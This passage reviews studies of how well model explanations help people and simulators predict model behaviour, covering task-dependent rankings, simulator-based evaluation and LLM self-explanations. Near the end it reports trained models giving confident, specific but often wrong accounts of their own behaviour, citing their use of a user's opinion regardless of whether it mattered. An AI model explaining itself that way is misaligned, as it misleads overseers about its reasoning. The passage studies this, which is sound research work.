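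Xuan and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. People found the counterfactual sentence hard to read, and it led to fewer mistakes about unstated information than the other three explanations. But the model was just as hard to read, and people misread it almost as often as the map and the importance chart, with no significant difference from either. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, and some may have been harder to judge than others.

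The experiment matters for other tests because most of them have no "cannot infer" option. Suppose a researcher gives people the importance chart and asks whether raising a patient's BMI would raise the predicted risk. Someone who realises that the chart doesn't show this has to guess, and will be right about half the time. Someone who wrongly assumes that a long bar means higher risk will be right whenever raising BMI does raise the predicted risk, and could easily score higher than the person who read the chart correctly.

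In the restaurant experiment, missing information can explain at most part of the counterfactual gap, because two of the three sentences stated the whole rule. If missing information were the main cause, counterfactual scores should be lowest under the least-misery rule, whose sentence was vaguer, but the published scores aren't broken down by rule.

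## When the choice of task changes which explanation looks best

A harder test lowers everyone's score but doesn't necessarily change which explanation leads to the highest scores. The ranking of explanations can change only if an explanation helps more with one kind of question than with another.

### A model of the scores

A short formula separates the two cases. It uses log-odds, a way of writing probabilities that has no upper or lower limit. If a user answers correctly with probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1.1 at 75% and about 2.2 at 90%. In the model, the log-odds are the sum of four parts:

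ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *u* + *t* + *e* + *i*

The user's ability is *u*. The task effect *t* is higher for easier kinds of question, and the explanation effect *e* is higher for more helpful explanations. The task-by-explanation interaction *i* is an extra gain or loss that applies only to a particular explanation on a particular task.

Suppose an average user has an ability of 0, simulation has a task effect of 1, and counterfactual questions have a task effect of 0. A sentence has an explanation effect of 0.5 and a chart has one of 0.2. The formula then gives these scores:

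| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual, no interaction | Counterfactual, chart gains an extra 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | **82%** | **62%** | 62% |
| Chart | 77% | 55% | **69%** |

Without an interaction between explanation and task, the sentence scores higher than the chart on both tasks, even though everyone does worse on the counterfactual questions. If the chart suits counterfactual questions and gains an extra 0.6 on them, it scores higher there but still lower on simulation. An extra 0.2 wouldn't change the ranking, because the sentence starts 0.3 ahead.

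When there is no interaction between task and explanation, any adequate task ranks the explanations in the same order. A task is adequate if scores have room to vary and there are enough answers to show a difference. If nearly everyone is guessing or gets full marks, the test can't rank the explanations.

Whether a small interaction between task and explanation exists can depend on the scale. In the restaurant experiment by Waterschoot and colleagues, the group that read a sentence beat the group without explanations by 8 percentage points on simulation and 9 on error detection. These gains look similar, but in log-odds they are about 0.46 and 0.80, because a percentage point is a larger change in log-odds when scores are near 100%. A change in which explanation does better doesn't depend on the scale, because the explanation with the higher percentage on a task also has the higher log-odds.

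### Longer rules slow people down on every task

Lage and colleagues expected some tasks to be harder than others, but thought the same explanations would be easiest to use on all of them. They recruited 900 people, 150 for each of six experiments. They varied the rules about what suits each alien by lengthening them from two lines to ten, introducing between one and five new concepts, or repeating the same conditions more often. For every version of the rules, participants answered a simulation question, a counterfactual question and a verification question, in which they judged whether a recommendation was consistent with the rules.

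Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about one second, and repetition made no clear difference. On the researchers' graphs, the times rise in much the same way for all three tasks, though counterfactual questions usually took the longest. Someone choosing between two versions of the rules would probably have picked the same one whichever task they timed.

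This is the best evidence for a stable ranking, but it has weaknesses. The statistical analysis has one term for the task and others for complexity, but none for their interaction. This sets *i* to zero in the notation above, so the analysis couldn't have found an interaction. The claim that the pattern is the same everywhere is based on looking at the graphs, and only on response times, because complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think the effects appeared in response times because they had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed.

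Lage and colleagues analyzed only 367 of the 900 people. They dropped anyone who couldn't complete a set of three practice questions, one of each kind. This sensibly removed people who were clicking through for the money, but it also removed anyone who could simulate the rules and couldn't answer a counterfactual question. An explanation is most likely to help these people with one task and not another.

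The explanations were also all lists of rules. A ten-line list is slower to use than a two-line list on every task, but this is weak evidence about whether a list beats a chart on every task.

Error detection was faster than simulation in the restaurant experiment, but verification was slower than simulation in all six alien experiments, by about 4 to 16 seconds, although people were at least as accurate. The difference probably comes from the details of the questions rather than from one task being inherently easier. To verify a meal, participants had to find which food groups its two ingredients belonged to and then check them against the rules, whereas in simulation they could tick any food groups that would satisfy the alien. In the restaurant experiment, rejecting a restaurant could take fewer sums than predicting one.

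### Last on one test and first on the other

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on both simulation and counterfactual questions. Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a short rule that is usually enough to produce the output. A prototype explanation shows a similar known case and the features that make it similar. A decision-boundary explanation edits the input step by step until the output changes. The fifth kind combined the other four. The 32 students took 39 tests between them and gave 2,166 answers.

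The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had the explanations. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+5.7** (± 9.1) | +5.3 (± 10.6) | −0.5 |
| Anchor | +0.9 (± 10.5) | +5.7 (± 7.9) | +4.8 |
| Prototype | −2.6 (± 9.6) | **+9.5** (± 8.6) | +12.2 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 (± 11.9) | +2.5 (± 11.6) | +3.4 |
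| All four combined | −2.1 (± 8.5) | +7.4 (± 9.4) | +9.4 |

Prototypes ranked last on the simulation test and first on the counterfactual test, so a researcher who had run only one of these tests would have dropped or recommended them depending on which one it was.

With prototypes, the gain on counterfactual questions was significant (p = .032) and the loss on simulation wasn't (p = .566), but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. The difference between them is 12.2 points, with a standard error of about 6.5, calculated from the published intervals. That falls a little short of the usual threshold for significance, and some of the difference is probably luck because it is the largest of five such differences. If explanations had no effect, at least one of ten independent tests would still reach p = .032 about 28% of the time.

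Choosing between prototypes and LIME needs a further comparison. Prototypes were 8.3 points behind LIME on simulation and 4.3 ahead on counterfactual questions, a swing of 12.6 points. Its standard error is nearly 10. (These sums treat the estimates as independent, which is only roughly true because the same students took both tests.)

Even if the reversal is real, the type of question may not have caused it. People could see the explanation during the counterfactual test but had to remember what they had learned for the simulation test. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them next to the input, in which case the reversal would be an effect of memory or layout. The prototype method also uses its own neural network, so people who saw prototypes and people who saw LIME explanations were predicting the outputs of different models.

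Some explanations seem to leave out the information needed to answer a counterfactual question. In one example, the model gave a positive rating to a review that called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor listed that single word as the condition for the rating. The counterfactual question changed several words, including "bittersweet", and the rating became negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain the word, so readers couldn't use it to predict the rating of a review without it. Across all five kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

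Ranking the explanations by students' ratings would have given yet another order. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had reached its output. LIME got the highest average on both datasets, 5.4 for the income data and 4.8 for the film reviews. Its high rating on the income data matched its test results, a gain of 11 points across the two tests (p = .014), but on the reviews the gain was one point. Prototypes got the lowest rating on the income data, 4.2.

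In the counterfactual test, a one-point increase in rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for incomes. Hase and Bansal do not claim that there is no link, but these intervals rule out a strong one, and a researcher would need a fairly strong link to use ratings in place of the test.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

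The clearest reversal comes from the apartment-price model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people saw the same apartments, and everyone who had a model saw the same model prices for the ordinary apartments. The models differed only in how many features they used and whether participants could see the weights. For each test apartment, participants guessed the model's price, then saw it, then estimated what the apartment had sold for.

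The last apartment was used to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model followed its own rule, but the rule priced the apartment far too high. The further people's own estimates fell below the model's price, the more they were counted as correcting the mistake.

| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's prices | Average price given to the three-bathroom apartment |
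|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | **$132,000** | $1.48 million |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | **$1.25 million** |

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were by far the best at predicting it (p < .001), but on average they also stayed closest to its worst price estimate. Overall, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't (p = .003). With two features, then, showing the weights looked good when the task was to predict the model and bad when the task was to correct it. With eight features, the two measures agreed, since the averages on both were worse when the weights were visible.

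The researchers had expected the opposite, because someone who can see that each bathroom adds $350,000 has enough information to realise that the model will overprice a tiny apartment with three bathrooms.

The apartment was invented and had no true price, so the table can't show whose estimate was closest. A second unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had really been sold. For this one, people who could see the model's weights deviated from the model's price no less than people who couldn't, but their estimates were further from the sale price (p < .001). People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one, although the model helped on ordinary apartments.

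A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as large, gave much the same results for simulation and for the three-bathroom apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, then revised their prices. This time, those who could see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two accounts of this. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people set their own price with their guess at the model's price still on the screen. When the model's price was too high, people who guessed it accurately started from too high a number. People who couldn't see the model's weights wrongly assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. That mistake may have helped them correct the model's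 error by giving them a better starting number.

The other possible reason is overload, since showing the weights gives people more to read and they may fail to notice that the apartment is unusual. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at each apartment before the model appeared.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, dropped the step in which people guess the model's price. The harm persisted, which suggests that anchoring on that guess was not its only cause. People who could see the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for people who couldn't (p < .001). However, half of the participants saw a message that unusual apartments might be outliers, and in that half both groups gave an average of $1.27 million.

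The result fits the idea that visible weights draw attention away from the apartment and that a warning draws it back, but the researchers didn't record where people looked or what they were thinking. The result also doesn't quite show that the amount of information causes the distraction. In the first experiment, people who saw eight weights had more to read than people who saw two, yet they gave the three-bathroom apartment a lower price.

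Showing users a model's weights can therefore help them simulate the model but make them worse at correcting its mistakes. This harm depends on the procedure, since a one-sentence warning removed it.

### Maps that show the answer

Attention may also explain an odd result with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gave two tasks to 42 people with some machine learning experience. In the first, participants studied two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses, then chose which would do better. One had learned from mislabelled pictures and mostly detected cars. In the second, a counterfactual task, participants said whether the model's answer would change when a large part of an image was blurred.

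Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two common methods. Others saw "oracle" maps, which the researchers designed to point to the right answer. Participants saw the maps either only while learning or during both learning and the test.

| Maps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, learning only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
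| GradCAM, learning only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, learning only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, learning and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, learning and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, learning and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SmoothGrad ranked first for choosing a model when people had to remember the maps and last when the maps stayed in view. But each row describes only five to seven people, so one or two unusually good or bad participants could produce much of that gap.

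Im and colleagues conclude that explanations did help people describe the models, but this is true only of the oracle maps on the first task. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains and buses, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. With so few people, the results with oracle maps and without maps are not clearly different.

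On the second task, the maps seem to have made descriptions worse. The most useful pattern to notice was that blurring didn't change the model's answer when it had found no train or bus in the original image. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only three of the 24 with real maps did. An exact test gives p = .002, so chance is an unlikely explanation even in a study this small. One participant with GradCAM maps wrote instead about streaks of similar colour. People who have a map to interpret may stop looking for simpler patterns in the answers, much as people with visible weights seem to have stopped looking at the apartment.

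The oracle maps also show that people can score well below what the available information allows. For the first task, the maps always revealed the correct answer, yet people who could see them during the test scored only 75.6%.

### Rules or weights

The wine and mushroom experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of decision trees and lists of weights as explanations on two tasks. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people understand rules or weights better.

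| Task | Wines | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting, explanation visible | No clear difference | Trees ahead, 78.7% to 65.6% |
| Predicting from memory | Weights ahead, 72.3% to 63.9% | No clear difference |
| Changing the answer | Weights ahead, 43.6% to 26.8% | No clear difference |

"No clear difference" here means that the paper reports none at p < .005, a strict threshold that could hide a modest gap.

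Trees do best in the first row, but the clear results shift towards weights when the explanation is taken away or users are asked for an edit. This apparent interaction between task and explanation is uncertain because the lead doesn't clearly change from one explanation to the other within either column, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the gap between trees and weights changes with the task. The better explanation clearly changes only between wines and mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute this to the less linear relationships in the mushroom data, which suit a tree, and to the mushroom tree being slightly smaller.

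They explain the shift between tasks by how students used each explanation. A tree is hard to follow from memory, while weights leave students with a rough sense of which attributes raise or lower the answer. This also helps them change an answer, because they can pick a strong attribute and change it by a large amount. People with trees made smaller changes, which were probably more likely to fall short of the network's own threshold.

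The researchers' computer model of a user chooses among such strategies. For each question, the simulated user picks the one with the highest value, defined as

value = chance of being right − cost per second × expected time.

People might choose a less accurate method because it is faster. In a condition where participants saw trees on some questions and weights on others, following the tree was the better choice in the model, even for wines. Judging wines by weights was slightly more accurate, but took an estimated 11.1 seconds instead of 9.1.

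The model also suggests that people can use the same explanation in more and less accurate ways. For wines, forming an impression of each weight's influence gave 73.3% accuracy, while rough multiplication and addition gave 48.1%, because the numbers were awkwardly large. For mushrooms, the rough arithmetic was more accurate, at 62.7% compared with 52.8% for forming an impression.

Across 12 combinations of data, explanation and visibility, the simulated scores correlated with people's scores at .91 for prediction and .72 for changing the answer. A good match was likely because the researchers had fitted the model to the same people's answers. The match shows only that these strategies could have produced the pattern. The fixed task order and the lack of feedback on edits may also have affected people given trees differently from people given weights.

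### How strong is the case?

The evidence is strong enough to show that reversals can happen. In the apartment experiments, visible weights improved simulation but made people worse at correcting mistakes. Both effects were highly significant and appeared again in a second sample. In the fake-review experiment, a word list more than doubled the share of flipped reviews without improving guesses, which is good evidence that a benefit can appear on one task but not another. The remaining evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers sometimes cite the recommender study for a similar contrast, but its planned tests found no significant difference.

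How often reversals happen is much less clear. The alien and restaurant experiments found none, but neither was a strong test. One compared longer and shorter versions of the same kind of explanation, and in the other the explanations barely differed.

Most studies are also too small to detect whether an explanation's benefit depends on the task. Suppose accuracy is around 70% and the benefit is 10 percentage points larger on one task than on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs about 660 independent answers for each combination of task and explanation, twice as many as for a 10-point benefit on a single task. Hase and Bansal had about 200 per combination, and Waterschoot and colleagues had about 180. Answers from the same person aren't independent, although giving everyone both tasks helps by cancelling out differences in ability.

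Other factors may matter more than the task. LIME's gain was 11 points on income data and one point on film reviews. That difference is about as large, and as uncertain, as the difference between tasks for prototypes. The user can matter too, but the simple formula assumes that an explanation helps strong and weak users equally.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five language models each read a transcript of another model's behaviour, with or without that model's own explanation, and predicted what would happen if the input were different. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but hurt the stronger ones. These explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Stronger readers could already work out a good deal from the transcript, so believing the explanations presumably did them more harm. An earlier study, which used classification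 decisions about tables of data, had found that such explanations helped. *Would this change your answer?* used mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, and the paper suggests that this difference may explain the disagreement.

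## Replacing participants with algorithms and language models

Comparing ten explanations on three tasks would take nearly 20,000 answers, at about 660 for each combination of task and explanation. Studies with people rarely collect close to that many, and most test only a few well-known explanations. Some researchers therefore first test explanations on simulators, which are algorithms or language models that answer the test questions in place of people.

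A simulator receives what a participant would see, such as an applicant's details and a feature attribution, and answers the same question. Researchers run it with and without the explanation and attribute the difference in its answers to the explanation. Testing another explanation then takes little extra work, but it is hard to know whether people would benefit as much as the simulator does.

### Agents trained to answer one kind of question

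In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used machine-learning models in place of participants, a method they call SimEvals. They trained a separate model for each explanation in each of three uses. Each model learns from examples that pair the information a participant would see with the right answer, and then answers new questions. It starts with no knowledge of the subject, so a high score means the information was enough to work out the answer.

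One use was model simulation. Another was a counterfactual task, which asked whether the model's output would increase if one feature increased. The third was finding faulty training data, which meant determining whether someone had filled in missing ages with the average age before training the model. This third use is debugging rather than error detection because it concerns the whole model, not whether a particular output is right.

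For simulation, the researchers compared their agents with the students in Hase and Bansal's study. For the other two uses, they recruited 160 online workers, 20 for each condition. Each worker practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more. One of the explanations came from a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can see what each feature contributes.

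| Use | Information shown | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual | LIME | **94.5%** | **69.4%** |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Faulty data | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | SHAP | **100%** | **67.4%** |
| | GAM | **100%** | 64.4% |
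| | Model outputs only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

(The agents had 16 training examples for simulation and counterfactual questions. Each question about faulty data covered 1,000 cases.)

People scored 7 to 36 points below the agents, so an agent's score can't be used to estimate human accuracy. But when agents scored much higher with one explanation than with another, people also scored higher with it. Small differences between the agents' scores are much less informative. On the counterfactual questions, training the agents on 1,000 examples instead of 16 reverses the order of their scores for SHAP, GAM and no explanation.

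In the human results, which explanation worked better clearly depended on the task, and the agents reproduced this interaction. LIME beat SHAP by 28 points on the counterfactual questions, while SHAP beat LIME by 19 on faulty data, a swing of 47 points, or about five times its standard error. However, the tasks differed in presentation as well as in the question asked. People saw one case at a time in the counterfactual task and scatter plots of 1,000 cases in the faulty-data task.

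Chen and colleagues had expected LIME to do best on the counterfactual questions, because a positive SHAP score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. Suppose a model subtracts two points for every missed payment, and the average applicant has missed five. Someone who has missed two gets a SHAP score of +6 for missed payments, because they have missed three fewer than average. One more missed payment would still lower the output. LIME fits a simple linear model around the applicant, so the sign of a feature's weight shows which way the output moves when that feature increases.

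The simulation rows are weaker evidence than they look, partly because three conditions would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. The agents also saw an explanation of the item they had to predict, which Hase and Bansal did not allow in their simulation test. The students' scores seem to combine the simulation and counterfactual tests, since LIME's 11-point gain is the one Hase and Bansal found on the income data across both. The comparison also left out prototypes, which would have been the most interesting case to simulate because their effect reversed between the students' two tests.

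### Which properties help with which task

Knowing that LIME beat SHAP on one question doesn't tell a researcher how a new explanation will do. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore compared properties rather than named methods. All their explanations were lists of feature weights, and they adjusted the weights to have one or more of these properties:

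- **Faithful** weights reproduce the model's output near the input as closely as possible.
- **Sparse** weights are zero for most features.
- **Robust** weights stay much the same when the input changes slightly.

The simulated user was a decision tree, at most two questions deep, trained on ten examples. The researchers rounded its numbers to one significant figure, roughly as a person might. To simulate a user in a hurry, they had it add only the two largest weights.

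The simulated user had three tasks: predicting the model's output (simulation), predicting whether the output would go up or down if an input changed (counterfactual), and detecting whether the model used forbidden features, as when a bank employee checks whether a loan model used an applicant's gender. The researchers then gave people the same tasks, presented as stories about doctors treating aliens.

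| Task | Best explanation for the simulated user | Result with all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden features | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Counterfactual | Robust | Robust clearly beat only sparse |
| Simulation | Faithful and sparse, about equal | Faithful clearly beat only sparse-and-robust |
| Simulation under time pressure | Sparse | No clear differences |

The predictions make sense. A sparse explanation may leave out a forbidden feature that had a small effect, but an employee checking for illegal decisions needs to know about it. In the counterfactual task, the model's output followed a long-term trend with small ripples on top. A robust explanation describes the trend, while a faithful one describes the nearest ripple, which may slope down even though a larger change would raise the output.

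The simulation predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, and seven held among all participants in the human study. No significant difference went in the opposite direction. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks, which left about ten for each explanation in each condition. Nofshin and colleagues write in their introduction that the simulation correctly anticipated all their main findings, but this overstates the results for everything except forbidden features.

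13 of the 17 differences held among the better-scoring half of each group. The researchers suggest that simulated users resemble people who have worked out how to use the explanation. That may be right, but the better-scoring half of a group of ten is five people. Dropping the low scorers also shrinks the spread within each group, which makes differences look more significant than they are.

The change in the best property is hard to attribute to the task alone, because each task also used a different made-up model. The researchers picked each model because it separated the explanations well, and they favoured test questions that the simulated user had answered correctly only with the explanation they expected to win. So even the confirmed results show only what can happen under favourable conditions and don't measure how much these properties usually matter.

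A simulator can make errors that people don't. People did better than the simulated user at spotting forbidden features because they tended to treat any nonzero weight as a sign that the doctor had used the feature. The tree had learned the highest cutoff that fitted its ten training examples, so it missed small weights.

### Precision and generality

Language models can explain their own answers in words, and other language models can read those explanations. The usual test is a counterfactual task, in which the reader predicts the model's answer to a changed question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues) proposed two measures for this task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a model that answers that dolphins can swim and explains that all aquatic animals can swim.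 A reader would infer that the model will also say starfish can swim. If the model says they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not starfish can swim.

Both measures use only changed inputs for which the explanation lets the reader infer an output.

- **Precision** is the share of those inputs on which the model does what the reader inferred.
- **Generality** is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those inputs, so it is higher when they are more diverse.

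If the explanation about aquatic animals leads a reader to expect a yes for salmon, sharks, seals and starfish, and the model answers yes for three of them, precision is 75%. An explanation that mentioned only dolphins might be perfectly precise, but it would apply to few questions about anything else.

Nobody can infer the exact wording of longer outputs, such as summaries, so Limpijankit and colleagues split each explanation into small pieces of information, like "the key event" or "quotes". They count a changed input only if it contains all the pieces, and they define precision as the share of those pieces that appear in the new output.

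Human annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations this way. For news summaries, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 and generality about 0.5. For medical advice, precision was 0.51 to 0.59 and generality 0.20 to 0.26. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, correctly 96% of the time for news but only 57% for medicine, which may have affected the medical scores. When the researchers made the model follow its explanation, precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the medical scores are low because the model doesn't do what its explanations describe.

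Precision can be high even if an explanation taught the reader nothing. For example, most people would expect a news summary to include the key event without being told. The precision scores include no comparison with readers who had no explanation, so they can't separate what the explanation added from what readers would have guessed anyway.

### Do self-explanations help?

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared language-model simulators with people on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. Among 28 people reading GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain smaller than its standard error if the answers are independent. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

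Someone who ran only the simulators would have expected a large benefit. The simulators could apparently decline to guess, while people couldn't, so part of the simulators' gain may have come from attempting more questions. On questions that both answered, the simulator's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

The participants' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. For example, one participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

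The form of the explanation also matters. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares language models' own explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages and had GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three small language models. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

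| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | **18 to 24** |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3 to 4 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 2 |
| Most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

Verbalised attributions can work better than a model's own justification if they quote a whole sentence. Rewriting them fluently seems to have removed something useful. The yes-or-no study found no advantage for step-by-step reasoning over later justifications, so this ranking may apply only to questions about a passage.

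To check what the simulator had learned from the reasoning, Hong and Roth also gave it one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, raised the simulator's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that wasn't specific to Llama, such as a remark that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Such information helps a reader predict any competent model, so that part of the gain is much weaker evidence that the reader understands Llama in particular.

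### When an explanation hurts the better reader

Whether explanations help or hurt can even depend on the simulator. In *Would this change your answer?*, released in August 2026, trained explanations helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones. Each simulator read a real conversation in which a model had behaved oddly, and judged whether a particular edit would change that behaviour. In one conversation, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

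Explanations from models without special training didn't help any of the five simulators. The explanations with mixed effects came from models that the researchers had trained on the findings of thousands of such investigations.

A separate test suggests why these explanations could mislead a strong simulator. The researchers gave a trained model moral questions in which the user had already stated an opinion, and asked it to explain its answers. The smaller of two trained models attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. It had learned to produce plausible explanations, but they barely depended on whether the opinion had changed its answer.

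### Answering without the explanation

Unlike SimEvals agents, language models already know a great deal about film reviews and professions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues argued in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) that the models can use this knowledge to answer the test questions largely without using the explanation.

They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a biography. Some prompts gave only the task and the class names, some added examples of the classifier's outputs, and some added both examples and explanations. The classifier was wrong on half the items, so always giving the true answer would score 50%, as in Hase and Bansal's balanced test.

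Given only the class names, the simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The simulators and the classifier probably misclassify the same confusing biographies, and balancing the items can't prevent that.

Adding explanations changed little. Predictions from different prompts, including the one with only class names, agreed 77% to 90% of the time. Explanations based on concepts (groups of related words that the classifier seems to use) mostly raised scores by one to three points for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama, did slightly worse with explanations.

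The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. When the classifier had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method linked dentists to "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another showed only that words like "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against a dentist. The simulators' average score was 71.2% with either method. Telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

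An earlier version of the test hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that simulators would have to use the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation could then score well just by revealing the names. They made up an explanation that only linked each label to its real name, for example "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it scored 2.2 points higher than the best real concept explanation and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it made almost no difference.

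The objection has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, and the topics were familiar. Small gains might also mean that the explanations contained little new information. Gains were clearest on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helped the simulators less. GPT-5-mini clearly did use the step-by-step reasoning in Hong and Roth's experiment.

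Subtracting the score obtained without an explanation also deals with part of the problem. But if prior knowledge determines most answers, good and useless explanations will both produce gains close to zero.

### What the score says about people

A SimEvals agent's score mainly measures whether an explanation contains the information a question requires. If an agent with plenty of training examples does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks that information, and a researcher has a good reason not to spend money testing it on people. A high score shows that the information is there, but people may not find it. With SHAP and GAM, agents scored 100% on faulty data, while people scored only about 65%.

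Tests with agents can therefore predict a reversal caused by what each explanation contains, such as the one between LIME and SHAP, but they are much less likely to predict one caused by how people behave. In the apartment experiment, visible weights made people worse at correcting the model's mistake, but an agent that reads every number and never anchors on its first guess would presumably have benefited from them. Nofshin and colleagues built some human limits into their simulated user, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues did the same in their model of people using rules and weights, but researchers have to know which limits matter before adding them.

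A language model's score is harder to interpret, because prior knowledge can hide an explanation's value and a null result can have more than one cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers also gave simulators the output of three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of the tools improved accuracy, but they changed 8% to 16% of the main simulator's answers. That simulator used the information but was misled about as often as it was helped, which calls for a different remedy than if it had ignored the information.

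It is also unclear which simulator a given group of users resembles, since a person may read well on one topic and poorly on another. A simulator's score is evidence only about that simulator until it has shown the same gains as people on the same questions. In the one direct comparison with self-explanations, simulators gained 15 to 31 points and people gained two.

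## Choosing, combining and reporting tasks

Participants get tired and cost money, so researchers can ask each of them only a limited number of questions. The researchers have to decide which kinds of question to include and whether to combine the answers into one score.

These decisions may help explain the mixed effects on objective understanding that Rong and colleagues found in their survey. Rong and colleagues count tests in which users look for undesired behaviour, such as a model's use of a forbidden feature, as tests of usability rather than understanding. They list 15 studies of this kind and 25 that measured objective understanding, with only two studies on both lists. When one study finds a benefit and another doesn't, the two often differ in task as well as in explanation, model and participants.

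### Two questionnaires that mixed their questions

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations of an algorithm that sorts graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Of the 199 participants, 70% knew little or nothing about algorithms. Four groups each used a different interface. Two interfaces let people change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update, while the other two showed fixed profiles. One interface of each type was "white-box", which means it also showed how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

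Everyone then answered 12 questions:

- Three were about unnamed attributes. The researchers hid an attribute's name and asked whether increasing it would raise, lower or not affect the applicant's chances. Most people would guess that better grades help, so hiding the name stops them from answering with common sense.
- Four were counterfactual questions, which the researchers call alternative predictions. One asked whether a higher verbal score or a higher quantitative score would help an applicant more.
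- Five were simulation questions, or decision predictions. Participants predicted an applicant's category or chose which of three applicants had the best chance.

The researchers added up the correct answers. The control group averaged 4.6 out of 12. With interactive interfaces, the white-box group averaged 7.5 and the black-box group 6.9. With static interfaces, the white-box group averaged 6.0 and the black-box group 5.2. In the text, the researchers describe all four gains over the control group as significant, but the regression table shows no significant gain for the static black-box interface.

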